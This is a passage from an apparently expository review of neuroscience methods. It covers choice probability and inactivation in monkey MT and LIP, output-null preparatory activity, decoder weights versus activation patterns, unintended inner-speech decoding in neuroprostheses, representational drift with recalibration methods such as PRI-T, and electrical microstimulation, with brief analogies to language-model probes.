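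The experimenters used a quantity called choice probability to measure how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice. To calculate it, they showed the same stimulus many times and sorted the neuron's spike counts by the choice the monkey made. Choice probability is the chance that a count drawn at random from one group exceeds a count drawn at random from the other, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing doesn't predict the choice. Because the stimulus is identical each time, differences in the motion can't account for a higher value.

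The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time. They estimated that it silenced a sphere of cortex about 2.5 millimetres in radius, and confirmed the silencing with electrodes in every session. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted the monkey's choices with the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))),

where P is the probability of choosing a given target, x is the strength of motion towards it, β is the monkey's sensitivity and α its bias.

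| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7%, not statistically significant |

If β were 2 and the monkey had no bias, it would choose correctly 88% of the time at a motion strength of 1. Accuracy would fall to 65% if β were 68.5% lower, and to 87% if β were 3.7% lower. Silencing MT no longer impaired the monkeys when the researchers moved the patch outside the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, so the drug hadn't simply made them less alert. Stimulating MT also shifts such judgements, as a later section describes.

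The area that better predicted the choice was therefore the one whose loss mattered less. This can happen because neurons that contribute to a choice may each correlate with it only weakly. If a choice depended on the average of 100 independent, equally noisy neurons, each neuron's correlation with that average would be only 1/√100 = 0.1, which corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.545. Neurons that receive the decision after it is made can all correlate strongly with it. Real MT neurons share some of their noise, so the similarity between 0.545 and the measured 0.54 may be a coincidence.

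The injections into LIP did affect another task. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate.

Other areas may have taken over LIP's function. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of recovery within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the same side of the visual field to limit any help from the other hemisphere, and again found no clear impairment.

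In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find that silencing LIP affected monkeys' choices. They mapped the part of LIP whose neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two others judged which of two flashes came first. In the first hundred trials after inactivation, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. This bias gradually faded and was almost gone by trial 500. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. The silenced neurons stayed silent, so the recovery had to come from other neurons.

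Brain scans give some support to this account. In *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, monkeys with one LIP inactivated sometimes chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against that side. On those trials, several areas in both hemispheres were more active, which may reflect compensation.

Compensation within a session doesn't fully explain the earlier null result. The median session in Katz and colleagues' study lasted 409 trials, and a bias that fell steadily to zero over that time would still average half its initial size. The smaller silenced volume, or compensation the monkeys had learned in earlier sessions, would have to account for the rest. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier stimulus discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time. Katz and colleagues found no impairment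 with the classic moving dots either, but they tried these in only two experiments.

The role of LIP may also depend on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* summarises experiments in which monkeys sorted motion directions into arbitrary categories. In those experiments, inactivating LIP indicated that it has a causal role in evaluating the stimulus itself.

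The two inactivation studies disagree about whether LIP normally contributes to motion decisions, but in both, monkeys could make these decisions well with much of LIP silenced in one hemisphere. A decoder fitted to LIP would not have revealed this. Combining recording with inactivation can be more informative. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* reports experiments that compared choice probability for slow voltage fluctuations in MT and another visual area, V4, before and after silencing the local neurons. A choice signal that persists after the local neurons are silenced must come from elsewhere.

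### Activity that leaves the muscles still

Motor cortex becomes active well before a movement begins, while muscle activity stays largely unchanged. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that this preparatory activity consists of changes whose effects on the muscles cancel out. The standard explanation had been that it was a weak version of movement activity, too weak to trigger movement.

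Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the muscle command is the sum of their firing rates, x₁ + x₂.

| | Firing rates | Muscle command (x₁ + x₂) | Difference (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | (10, 10) | 20 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach right | (15, 5) | 20 | 10 |
| Preparing to reach left | (5, 15) | 20 | −10 |

A decoder that reads the difference between the two neurons' activity identifies the planned reach perfectly, even though the muscle command never changes. The direction (1, −1) is output-null, meaning that moving the neural state along it doesn't change the output, whereas moving along the output-potent direction (1, 1) does. Null directions are common in large populations. With 100 neurons and ten independent muscle commands, for example, 90 of the 100 dimensions are null. A researcher who finds a readable direction therefore can't assume that it is output-potent.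 A later section describes a similar gap in Mamba between the concepts researchers can read and those they can steer.

In the experiment, monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching. Kaufman and colleagues fitted linear weights that predicted muscle activity from neural activity during the reach, then applied the same weights to the waiting period. The predicted muscle activity was very small, so most of the preparatory activity lay in null dimensions.

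Lebedev (2017), in *Commentary: Cortical activity in the null space*, questioned this interpretation. In similar experiments by Georgopoulos and others, the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement during the wait. Lebedev suggested that eye position might explain the discrepancy, since Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at the centre and the other monkeys didn't. But the results need not conflict, because the population vector doesn't measure the command to the muscles. In the example above, the difference between the two neurons indicates the direction of the reach while the sum stays fixed. It is harder to answer Lebedev's other objection, that the fitted weights may not reflect real connections because a common input to cortex and muscles could produce the same correlations.

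Output-null activity can still affect the output later. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes such activity as essential to the overall computation even though it doesn't drive the output directly. Suppose that, at the signal to move, the circuit's recurrent connections rotate the state by a quarter turn around its resting point. The prepared state (15, 5) then becomes (15, 15), with a command of 30, and (5, 15) becomes (5, 5), with a command of 10. The preparation had no effect on the muscles while the monkey waited, but it determined which command they received afterwards. An experimenter who pushed the state along (1, −1) and measured only the immediate effect would wrongly conclude that the circuit didn't use that direction.

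### Decoder weights and encoding patterns

Researchers sometimes read a decoder's weights as a map of which neurons or sites encode a variable. This can go wrong even in very simple cases. Suppose that electrode 1 picks up a signal s plus interference n, while electrode 2 picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n.

If electrode 1 records a signal s plus noise n, and electrode 2 records only n, subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Read as a map of where the signal is encoded, these weights would suggest that both sites encode it equally strongly, but electrode 2 doesn't pick it up at all. Conversely, if electrode 1 records s alone and electrode 2 records s + n, the best weights are (1, 0), even though both electrodes pick up the signal.

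Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, therefore distinguish a decoder's weights from its activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel. For a decoder with a single output, the pattern is

a = Cw / var(w·x),

where C is the covariance matrix of the recordings. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, C in the first example has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula gives a = (1, 0), correctly assigning the signal to electrode 1 alone. In the second example it gives (1, 1).

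Whether weights or patterns are more useful depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. Someone building a communication device mainly needs accurate predictions, and a channel that records only interference may help with those.

The distinction between activation patterns and decoder weights also applies to language models. The steering vector described in the first section is an activation pattern because it is the difference between two average activities, while a probe consists of decoder weights. A probe and a steering vector for the same concept may therefore point in different directions. Neither shows by itself that the model uses the concept, because both are correlational.

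### Speech that the user did not mean to send

A decoder produces an output for any neural state, including states that arise when the user isn't trying to communicate. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied such states in four people who had lost intelligible speech to ALS or stroke and had electrodes in motor cortex. Imagining, hearing or silently reading a word mostly produced neural patterns similar to those for trying to say it, but weaker.

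Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder transcribed them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The researchers had trained these decoders partly on inner speech. Decoders trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on inner speech. This result matters more for privacy, because a device built for attempted speech might pick up words its user never tried to say.

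The researchers also looked for uninstructed inner speech. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during a trial. The language model treated each number separately, so it couldn't have produced this upward trend. When participants silently answered open-ended prompts, such as recalling a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The study thus shows that some verbal content can leak, but the decoding fell well short of transcribing free thought.

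Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first relies on a difference in average activity between attempted and inner speech, which they call the motor-intent dimension. They trained a decoder on both kinds of speech but labelled the inner speech as silence. This largely suppressed output during inner speech and preserved accuracy on attempted speech, but they tested it only on stored recordings. The second safeguard is for devices meant to decode inner speech, and keeps the decoder locked until the user imagines a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

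Other people's speech can also trigger a speech decoder. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, recorded from the surface of the brain in five epilepsy patients who could speak normally. They trained a classifier to distinguish seven spoken syllables from one another and from rest, then applied it while the patients watched and heard a woman say the same syllables. On average, it classified 36.57% of the heard syllables as produced speech, ranging from 4.29% to 92.86% across patients.

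Some of the false detections had another cause, because the classifier also detected speech in 23.34% of the rest periods between heard syllables, compared with 0.72% of the rest periods in the speaking task. The recordings often came from different days, so the signals may have shifted between them. After the researchers rescaled each recording by its own rest periods, false detections fell to 21.14% for heard syllables and 7.50% for rest, so hearing speech still had a sizeable effect.

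A separate classifier distinguished speaking, hearing and rest with 91.68% accuracy, against a chance level of about 68%. Schippers and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether speech is produced or heard before decoding it, or adding heard speech as a category that the device discards. They didn't test either fix in a working interface, and it is unclear how often a device would decode heard speech by mistake with whole sentences or in paralysed users.

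### When the experimenter builds the causal link

In a brain–computer interface, the experimenter chooses how recorded neural activity affects the output. If the experimenter sets a cursor's velocity to v = Wx, where x is the recorded activity, each signal moves the cursor according to its weight in W. The null directions are exactly those along which x can change without changing Wx. Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate the corresponding weights for muscles from correlations, whereas here the experimenter knows W and can change it.

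A brain-computer interface makes the decoded activity move the cursor, but it doesn't make that activity move the user's arm. Lebedev points out that interfaces exploit correlations between neural activity and movement, whatever mechanism produces them. Their decoders fail on very different movements, which Lebedev takes as a sign that they don't capture the true causes. Good cursor control shows that the user can produce the activity the device needs, but the body may use other activity, or use the same activity differently.

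A speech decoder bypasses whatever normally stops inner speech from moving the mouth. Kunz and colleagues suggest that areas further downstream may block the output, that the activity may be too weak to trigger movement, or that movement may require a motor-intent signal. A decoder has no such protection unless its designers add it, for example by training it to treat inner speech as silence or by requiring a keyword.

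Similarly, if a developer connected a probe to a language model's output, for example to block a reply whenever the probe's value is high, the probed activity would affect what users see, whether or not the model uses it to compute the reply.

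## How neural codes drift and how decoders are kept working

The man who used a speech interface at home for nearly two years also had a linear cursor decoder, which he had to refit every day. A decoder's weights capture how neural activity related to movement when the researchers collected the training data. That relationship changes over days and weeks, even if the user or animal keeps doing the same thing equally well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, a gradual change in how a variable is encoded and by which neurons.

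### A familiar maze and a changing code

Driscoll and colleagues documented a much-studied case of drift in 2017. They trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a visual cue at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. They then used calcium imaging to follow hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for weeks after the mice had learned the task.

Many of these neurons fired most at a particular place in the maze, so sorting them by that place gave an orderly sequence from start to finish. When the researchers plotted the same neurons in the same order on later days, the sequence gradually became disordered, and other neurons now fired in sequence along the maze instead. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the recordings and report that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning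 had changed their tuning after two weeks, and 80% after 30 days. The mice's performance and movements stayed stable over this time, apart from some variation between sessions and a slight slowing in one mouse.

A linear decoder fitted to a single day's activity estimated the mouse's position with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 150 centimetres for guessing. Around ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode position reasonably well on any one day, but the best neurons kept changing, and no more than 1% of neurons consistently ranked in the top tenth. When Rule and colleagues applied a decoder fitted to one day to other days, its error grew with the number of days between them.

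They also fitted a single set of weights to several days at once. This decoder did slightly but significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, and much better than it would have if the population had drifted randomly. Drift doesn't harm a decoder if it stays in the decoder's null directions. In these mice, the drift was mostly along directions in which the neurons' activity already fluctuated together, but it also overlapped more than chance with the directions that encoded behaviour. Fixed weights could therefore keep working for longer than the changes in single neurons would suggest, but not indefinitely.

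### What a rotation does to a decoder

Suppose that a variable s moves the neural state along a direction c of length 1, so that x = sc plus noise. A decoder with weights w = c recovers s. If drift then turns the coding direction by an angle θ while the weights stay the same, the decoder's output becomes

w·x = s cos θ.

The signal shrinks to 0.87 of its original size at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees, and it disappears at 90 degrees. Beyond that, the decoder's output has the wrong sign. Doubling the output at 60 degrees would restore the signal's size but also double the noise.

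Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured how fast such rotations build up in T5, a clinical trial participant. They analysed 73 sessions over five years in which he controlled a cursor through two 96-electrode arrays in his motor cortex. The median angle between the weights of two decoders was 41 degrees for decoders fitted within one session and 71 degrees for decoders from sessions one to two weeks apart. The median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

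Two fits to noisy data will differ even if the code hasn't changed, as the 41-degree angle within a session shows, so the whole 71 degrees shouldn't be treated as drift. If the fitting errors are independent and similar in size, the cosines approximately multiply, which allows a rough correction. Dividing the cosine of 71 degrees (0.33) by the cosine of 41 degrees (0.75) gives 0.44, or a rotation of about 64 degrees in one to two weeks.

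A decoder can also fail without any rotation if the neurons' baseline firing rates change, which they can do within minutes. If a neuron has a weight of 0.2 centimetres per second for each spike per second, and its baseline rises by 5 spikes per second, the cursor drifts at 1 centimetre per second while the user tries to hold it still. After one to two weeks, the median bias in T5's decoders was 0.79 times the velocity he produced when pushing the cursor as hard as he could, enough to make control almost impossible. Updating the baselines easily fixes this problem. In one example from Wilson and colleagues, it raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In another, where the tuning had also changed, R² stayed near zero until they refitted the weights, which raised it to 0.53.

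Rotations can be undone as well, if they turn the whole code together. Write R for the rotation matrix, which satisfies RᵀR = I. The squared distance between two rotated states is

|Rx − Ry|² = (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y) = |x − y|²,

so states that were easy to tell apart remain so. As an example with two neurons, measure each rate relative to its average, and let state A be (3, 0) and state B be (0, 4). A quarter turn moves them to (0, 3) and (−4, 0), and the distance between them is still 5. A decoder with weights (1, 0) gave 3 and 0 before the turn and gives 0 and −4 after it. Turning the weights by the same amount, to (0, 1), restores the outputs of 3 and 0. We could equally well keep the old weights and turn the activity back before decoding it.

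To do either, we need to know R. If we have pairs of states xᵢ and yᵢ that should correspond, such as the average activity at each place in a maze on two different days, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the R that minimises Σ|yᵢ − Rxᵢ|². This R may include a reflection, which also preserves distances.

In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tested whether real drift has this form. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions of six mice over 47 days. Each mouse moved around a figure-of-eight maze with its head attached to a robotic arm that carried the microscope. The population's activity at the same place in the maze had an average correlation of 0.334 between two sessions. Aligning the sessions with a rotation raised this to 0.979. Alignment also raised the correlation in shuffled data, to 0.497, because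 a rotation in so many dimensions can fit a lot of noise.

The figure of 0.979 after alignment adds little to what Peters and colleagues had already found, which is that the pattern of similarities among positions hardly changed between sessions (a correlation of 0.957). The maze had 36 positions and each session had hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a rotation could match two sessions perfectly whenever the activity vectors for the positions had the same lengths and distances from one another in both. To rescue a decoder, a rotation estimated from some states must also work for others. It may also have to be estimated without labels, whereas here the researchers knew where the mouse was.

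### Why the code changes

Some apparent drift comes from the measurement. If an electrode moves slightly, it picks up different neurons, and the decoder fails even though every neuron fires as before. Chueh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metaplasticity and continual learning*, distinguish such displacement, and the tissue's reaction to an implant, from true representational drift. Imaging shows drift too, so moving electrodes can't be the whole explanation. But imaging can also produce apparent drift, because researchers must match cells across sessions. Peters and colleagues could match about half the cells between any two sessions, and a wrong match would look like a neuron that had changed its tuning. For T5's electrodes, it is unknown how much of the 71 degrees came from the brain and how much from the implant.

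The animal's behaviour may also change in ways the experimenter doesn't measure. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the gaze of 14 adults who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. Their gaze became more concentrated as pictures became familiar, and the parts of a picture they looked at differed more between sessions further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each picture that a participant had looked at less, and fed the dimmed pictures to an artificial vision network. The network's activity drifted in all four modules even though its weights were fixed.

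That shows changes in gaze alone can cause some drift, but not that they cause much of it in brains. The time between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variance in gaze differences, and Yuan and colleagues made no neural recordings. Peters and colleagues recorded both behaviour and neural activity. After they statistically removed the effects of position, velocity, acceleration and the force the mice applied, the code still drifted almost as fast. Subtler behaviour could still contribute. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) cites recordings from freely flying bats in which changes in flight path fully accounted for the apparent drift in the hippocampus.

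Haimerl and Machens attribute drift to neurons becoming more or less excitable over time. This would only scale an isolated neuron's responses up or down, but in a recurrent network it can also change what other neurons respond to. They show this in a model of six neurons that inhibit each other, each with its own preferred direction of input. When they made one neuron less excitable without changing any synapses, it inhibited its neighbours less, and the neighbours' tuning shifted towards its preferred direction.

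Adding up the spikes with the network's original weights still gave the right answer, because the neighbours made up for the quieter neuron. But an experimenter doesn't know these weights. In a larger model of 2,592 neurons, Haimerl and Machens fitted decoders to random samples of 5% of the neurons, and a decoder fitted on the first day got substantially worse on later days. A decoder fitted to many days recovered much of the lost performance, as in Rule and colleagues' mice. If real drift works like this, an experimenter's decoder can fail without the rest of the brain losing the signal.

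The more common explanation is that synapses change. Chueh and colleagues propose that learning to control a brain–computer interface sets off changes on three timescales. Synapses strengthen within seconds, the neurons become more excitable within minutes, and over hours or days the network rescales its synapses to restore the balance between excitation and inhibition. The rescaled network may not return to its earlier state, in which case the decoder no longer fits. They induced the first two changes in mice, but the role of rescaling is still an inference.

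A neuron's tuning should be able to drift further if its synapses change than if only its excitability does. In the excitability model, fixed synapses limit how far a neuron's preferred direction can shift. When Haimerl and Machens simulated noisy synaptic learning instead, preferred directions could eventually shift by any amount. Reported changes in preferred direction in monkey motor cortex cluster around zero and stay within 90 degrees, which fits the excitability model. However, the simulated synaptic changes also clustered around zero at first and spread out evenly only later, so limited changes in a short experiment are weak evidence against synaptic drift.

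Whatever causes drift seems to affect several brain areas together. Peters and colleagues calculated how much each of their four regions had drifted between two sessions, relative to that region's usual rate. The regions tended to drift more or less than usual at the same times, with an average correlation of 0.66, or 0.58 after accounting for measured behaviour. A brain-wide change in excitability might produce this correlation, as might some behaviour the researchers didn't record, but independent random changes at each area's synapses wouldn't.

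### Dynamics that outlast the recorded neurons

A drifting code can still follow a stable rule from moment to moment. Suppose that a population's activity follows z(t+1) = Dz(t), and drift then rotates the whole code, so that the new state is z′ = Rz. The new state follows

z′(t+1) = RDRᵀz′(t).

The matrix RDRᵀ has the same eigenvalues as D, so patterns of activity decay or oscillate at the same rates as before, but along different axes. If the dynamics stay the same, a decoder could keep using what it learned about them when conditions were better.

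Electrode arrays tend to pick up fewer neurons as they age. The usual response is to refit the entire decoder to the remaining signals, but a few neurons give a poor estimate of the population's dynamics. In *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Ryu and Shenoy (2017) tested an alternative in two monkeys with arrays in their motor cortex. They reused the dynamics matrix D from recordings made more than two years earlier and refitted only the part of the decoder that relates current spikes to the population's state.

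They then simulated a failing implant by ignoring about 60% of the electrodes. With the remembered dynamics, the two monkeys reached 19.4 and 13.9 targets per minute, compared with 6.0 and 8.0 when the decoder relearned the dynamics from the remaining electrodes. A standard decoder based on the physics of cursor movement did even worse, and the monkeys couldn't control it in 33 of 36 sessions. The remembered dynamics restored only 46% of the lost performance in one monkey and 22% in the other.

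This is good evidence that something about the dynamics in motor cortex stays useful for two years, but weaker evidence that the dynamics don't change at all. Kao and colleagues compared old dynamics learned from many electrodes with new dynamics learned from few, so the old dynamics could perform better even if they were slightly outdated. The method also still requires recalibration, because the researchers had to fit the current neurons to the remembered state.

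### How another brain area could keep up

A brain area that receives input from a drifting population has a problem similar to the decoder's. If Haimerl and Machens are right that the correct weights stay fixed, the area might not have to change. Otherwise, its synapses would have to adapt.

Rule and colleagues estimated how much adaptation the mouse data would require. They fitted a decoder for every day while penalising changes in the weights from one day to the next. Changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match decoders fitted freely to each day, which they consider within reach of real synapses. They also tried a simple learning rule in which each weight changes in proportion to its input and the latest error:

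w_new = w + η (v − w·x) x.

Here v is the true value of the variable and η sets the speed of learning. If the mouse is running at 20 centimetres per second and the estimate is 18, every neuron whose activity is above its average gets a slightly larger weight. With fast enough learning, this rule did about as well as the single decoder fitted to all days. But it requires an error signal, so something outside the drifting population, such as the mouse's view of the maze, would have to supply the correct value.

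Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, asked how well a downstream area could do without one. The area could track which neurons fire together. If two neurons have always fired together and stop doing so, one of them has probably changed its tuning. But noise also changes these correlations, so the area has to distinguish drift from chance.

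How hard it is for a downstream area to compensate for drift depends on how the drift is spread over the neurons. Suppose 100 neurons have preferred directions, and the downstream area can estimate each one to within about 10 degrees. In one case, every neuron shifts by 9 degrees overnight. In the other, ten neurons shift by 90 degrees and the rest don't shift at all. The average shift is 9 degrees in both cases, but in the first, no neuron's shift stands out from the noise. In the second, the ten that shifted are obvious, and the area can work out their new tuning from how they fire relative to the other 90. Statisticians call a distribution like the second one heavy-tailed, because very large changes are more common than a bell curve would predict.

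Micou and O'Leary simulated both kinds of drift, matched so that each made a fixed decoder fail after the same number of days. For the same drift rate and number of neurons, their adaptive decoder always coped better with sudden jumps. It eventually failed with either kind, because each day's estimate starts from the previous day's and the errors build up. Larger populations delayed the failure, because the number of pairs whose correlations can be compared grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons to track.

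Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in two sets of recordings from mice. In Driscoll and colleagues' parietal data, some neurons' preferred places shifted gradually, while others jumped from one stable place to another. In a fitted mixture model, jumps accounted for 73.6% of the changes in parietal cortex and 57.8% in visual cortex, where drift is slower. This fits the idea that fast-drifting areas need jumps more, but the difference between the areas could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the animals were doing different things in the two experiments. Micou and O'Leary describe the result as preliminary and present their decoder as a best case, not as a mechanism they have found in the brain. Artificial networks also drift if their training continues, so a probe may stop working after an update to the model it was fitted to.

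Knowing in advance which neurons will stay stable would help a downstream brain area or an engineer. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, analysed the same two sets of recordings. They measured each neuron's redundancy, meaning how much of its information about the task or stimulus other neurons also carry. More redundant neurons kept steadier tuning, and redundancy usually predicted stability better than tuning strength did. Heiney and colleagues suggest that this could help decoders last longer. However, redundant neurons add less new information to a decoder that already reads other neurons carrying the same information.

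### Keeping a decoder working

The most dependable remedy is supervised recalibration, in which the user aims at targets chosen by the computer and the software refits the decoder's weights. This can be repeated for as long as the electrodes pick up usable signals, but the user can't do anything else with the device during recalibration. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to recalibrate using data from ordinary use, when the software isn't given the user's intended target.

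Manifold alignment applies the rotation argument. Although a recording may have 192 channels, most of the activity related to the task lies in a small number of dimensions, the manifold. A version called factor-analysis stabilisation works as follows:

1. On a reference day, fit a factor-analysis model, which separates activity that channels share from noise private to each channel. Train a decoder on the shared part.
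2. On a new day, fit another factor-analysis model to the new activity, without any labels.
3. Use Procrustes analysis to find the rotation that best lines up the new model with the old one.
4. Rotate the new activity and feed it to the old decoder.

Without labels, the shape of the activity may not be enough to determine the rotation. If a population represents eight evenly spaced directions as eight points on a circle, turning the circle by 45 degrees gives the same set of points, so an alignment that is wrong by 45 degrees fits as well as the correct one. The method therefore depends on some channels keeping their tuning to determine the orientation. Fewer such channels remain as the gap between the two days grows.

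Wilson and colleagues take a different approach and use what the cursor does. Their method, PRI-T, treats the user's target as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a model in which something unobserved changes from step to step and has to be inferred from its effects. It has four steps:

1. Let the user control the cursor with the old decoder, however poorly.
2. For each possible target on the screen, calculate how probable the decoded velocities would be if he were aiming there.
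3. Combine these probabilities over time, assuming that he usually keeps the same target from one moment to the next.
4. Refit the decoder as if he had been aiming at the inferred targets, and give more weight to the moments when the inference is more certain.

Combining evidence over time makes a poor decoder's output usable for training. Suppose two targets are equally likely at first, and each decoded velocity is twice as likely if the user is aiming at one target as at the other. After five independent velocities, the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. An older method, retrospective target inference, waits until the user selects something and assumes the user was aiming for it. This is simpler, but it can't use movements that don't end in a selection.

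On pairs of sessions from T5's recordings where updating the baselines already worked fairly well, the two approaches performed about equally. PRI-T, alignment, and a neural-network version of alignment all reached around 90% of the accuracy of supervised recalibration, while updating only the baselines reached 78%. On pairs that were further apart, all the methods performed poorly, and they failed completely once the weights had rotated by about 90 degrees.

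An obvious response is to recalibrate often. If the code turned by 10 degrees a day in a constant direction, the original decoder would be useless by day nine, but one corrected every day would never be more than 10 degrees off. Wilson and colleagues tested this with a simulated user whose neural code drifted for 60 days at a rate matched to T5's. Chained methods start from the previous day's decoder or alignment, while single-step methods go directly from day 0 to the current day.

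| Method | Average time to reach a target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Original weights, with only the cursor's speed adjusted | 9.57 s |
| Alignment, single step | 8.58 s |
| PRI-T, single step | 7.91 s |
| Alignment, chained | About twice as long as with supervised recalibration |
| Retrospective target inference, chained | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T, chained | 1.50 s |
| Supervised recalibration | 1.54 s |

Chained alignment fell behind because it multiplies together all the rotations since day 0, so their errors accumulate. If each day's rotation were wrong by 5 degrees in an unrelated direction, the expected cosine after 60 days would be 0.996⁶⁰, or about 0.8, an error of around 37 degrees. To test whether such errors could be reversed, Wilson and colleagues let alignment run until the decoder was at least 70 degrees off, then tried each method on it. With plenty of data, alignment at best kept the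 error from growing. Both methods that infer targets reduced the error far below its starting point.

They could do this because the targets don't drift. A user who sees the cursor going the wrong way corrects it, and if the decoder is good enough for him to eventually reach the target, the cursor's path shows where he was heading. In stored recordings the user was reacting to a different decoder, so his corrections don't help. This would explain why PRI-T could recover from large errors in the simulation but not in the analysis of pairs of sessions.

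Daily recalibration doesn't need much data. After 30 simulated days, PRI-T performed about as well as supervised recalibration when each had 80 seconds of cursor control to learn from. PRI-T also worked better than retrospective target inference when neural signals were weak, because it could learn from the simulated user's failed attempts to select a target. Retrospective target inference, the older method, had too few examples when the user rarely succeeded.

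Wilson and colleagues then had T5 use PRI-T for a month with no supervised retraining after the first day. On days 7, 12, 14 and 28, they compared it with factor-analysis stabilisation and a fixed decoder with updated baselines. PRI-T was consistently the fastest. Factor-analysis stabilisation varied a lot in performance and often did no better than the fixed decoder.

PRI-T can last at least a month, since it hadn't failed when the test ended. But day 28 was easier than its date suggests, because T5's neural activity had apparently moved back towards its original pattern. The fixed decoder took 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 and only 3.61 on day 28. The simulation, by contrast, had assumed that drift keeps accumulating. The test also involved only one person, who was moving a cursor to random targets, so it was reasonable to assume that he was always aiming at something.

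Ordinary computer use is less structured, because people pause, read, or move the cursor out of the way. Wilson and colleagues therefore trained decoders on a second participant's sessions of email, web browsing and reading, then tested them on stored recordings from a structured task. PRI-T again needed less data than retrospective target inference. Wilson and colleagues compare its use of likely targets to a speech recogniser's use of a language model. If the software confidently infers the wrong target, retraining on that target teaches the decoder to repeat the mistake, a risk that supervised recalibration avoids.

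## How electrical microstimulation changes perception and choice

For more than a century, experimenters have used electric current to link brain activity with behaviour. They have little control over which neurons the current activates, but in some parts of the brain it shifts an animal's judgements in a predictable direction. These experiments support the strong form of the stimulation premise, that stimulation can change behaviour in the way the experimenter intends.

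### What a current pulse does

A pulse of current from a microelectrode changes the voltage around nearby neurons, and a large enough change makes a neuron fire. Axons, the fibres that carry spikes to other neurons, are especially easy to excite. A spike that starts partway along an axon travels both forward to the synapses and back to the cell body. A neuron can therefore fire even if its cell body is far from the electrode, as long as its axon passes close to the tip.

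Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009), in *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, found that even low currents activated a sparse set of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode tip, rather than every neuron in a small ball around it. They used calcium imaging to see which cells responded, because the current interferes with electrical recordings. They concluded that the current probably excites axons directly, in a volume only tens of micrometres across. The responding cells are scattered because the axons in that volume belong to scattered cells.

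The activated neurons then excite and inhibit others. *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex* (Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin, 2018) imaged this spread in anaesthetised rats with a voltage-sensitive dye. Single pulses and short trains of pulses produced activity that extended over a few millimetres. High-frequency trains produced a weaker sustained response over a smaller area than lower-frequency trains of the same duration.

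In the notation x + d, the experimenter sets the location, strength and timing of the current, but the local wiring largely determines d. Optogenetics gives more control. *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation* notes that light can target genetically defined groups of neurons and mainly activates cell bodies.

Microstimulation can still have a specific effect where neighbouring neurons have similar tuning, as they do in MT, the motion area that Katz and colleagues silenced. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) describes MT neurons as forming columns perpendicular to the brain's surface, each with its own preferred direction of motion. An electrode inside a column probably excites many axons from that column's neurons.

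Suppose a current activates 100 MT neurons equally, and each neuron contributes an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction, as in the population vector. If the preferred directions were random, the sum of the arrows would typically be about √100 = 10 long, in an unpredictable direction. If 60 neurons shared a preferred direction and the other 40 were random, the sum would be about 60 long in the shared direction, with an error of about √40 ≈ 6. The experimenter needs to know the column's preferred direction, but not which neurons the current activated.

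### Sensations from current alone

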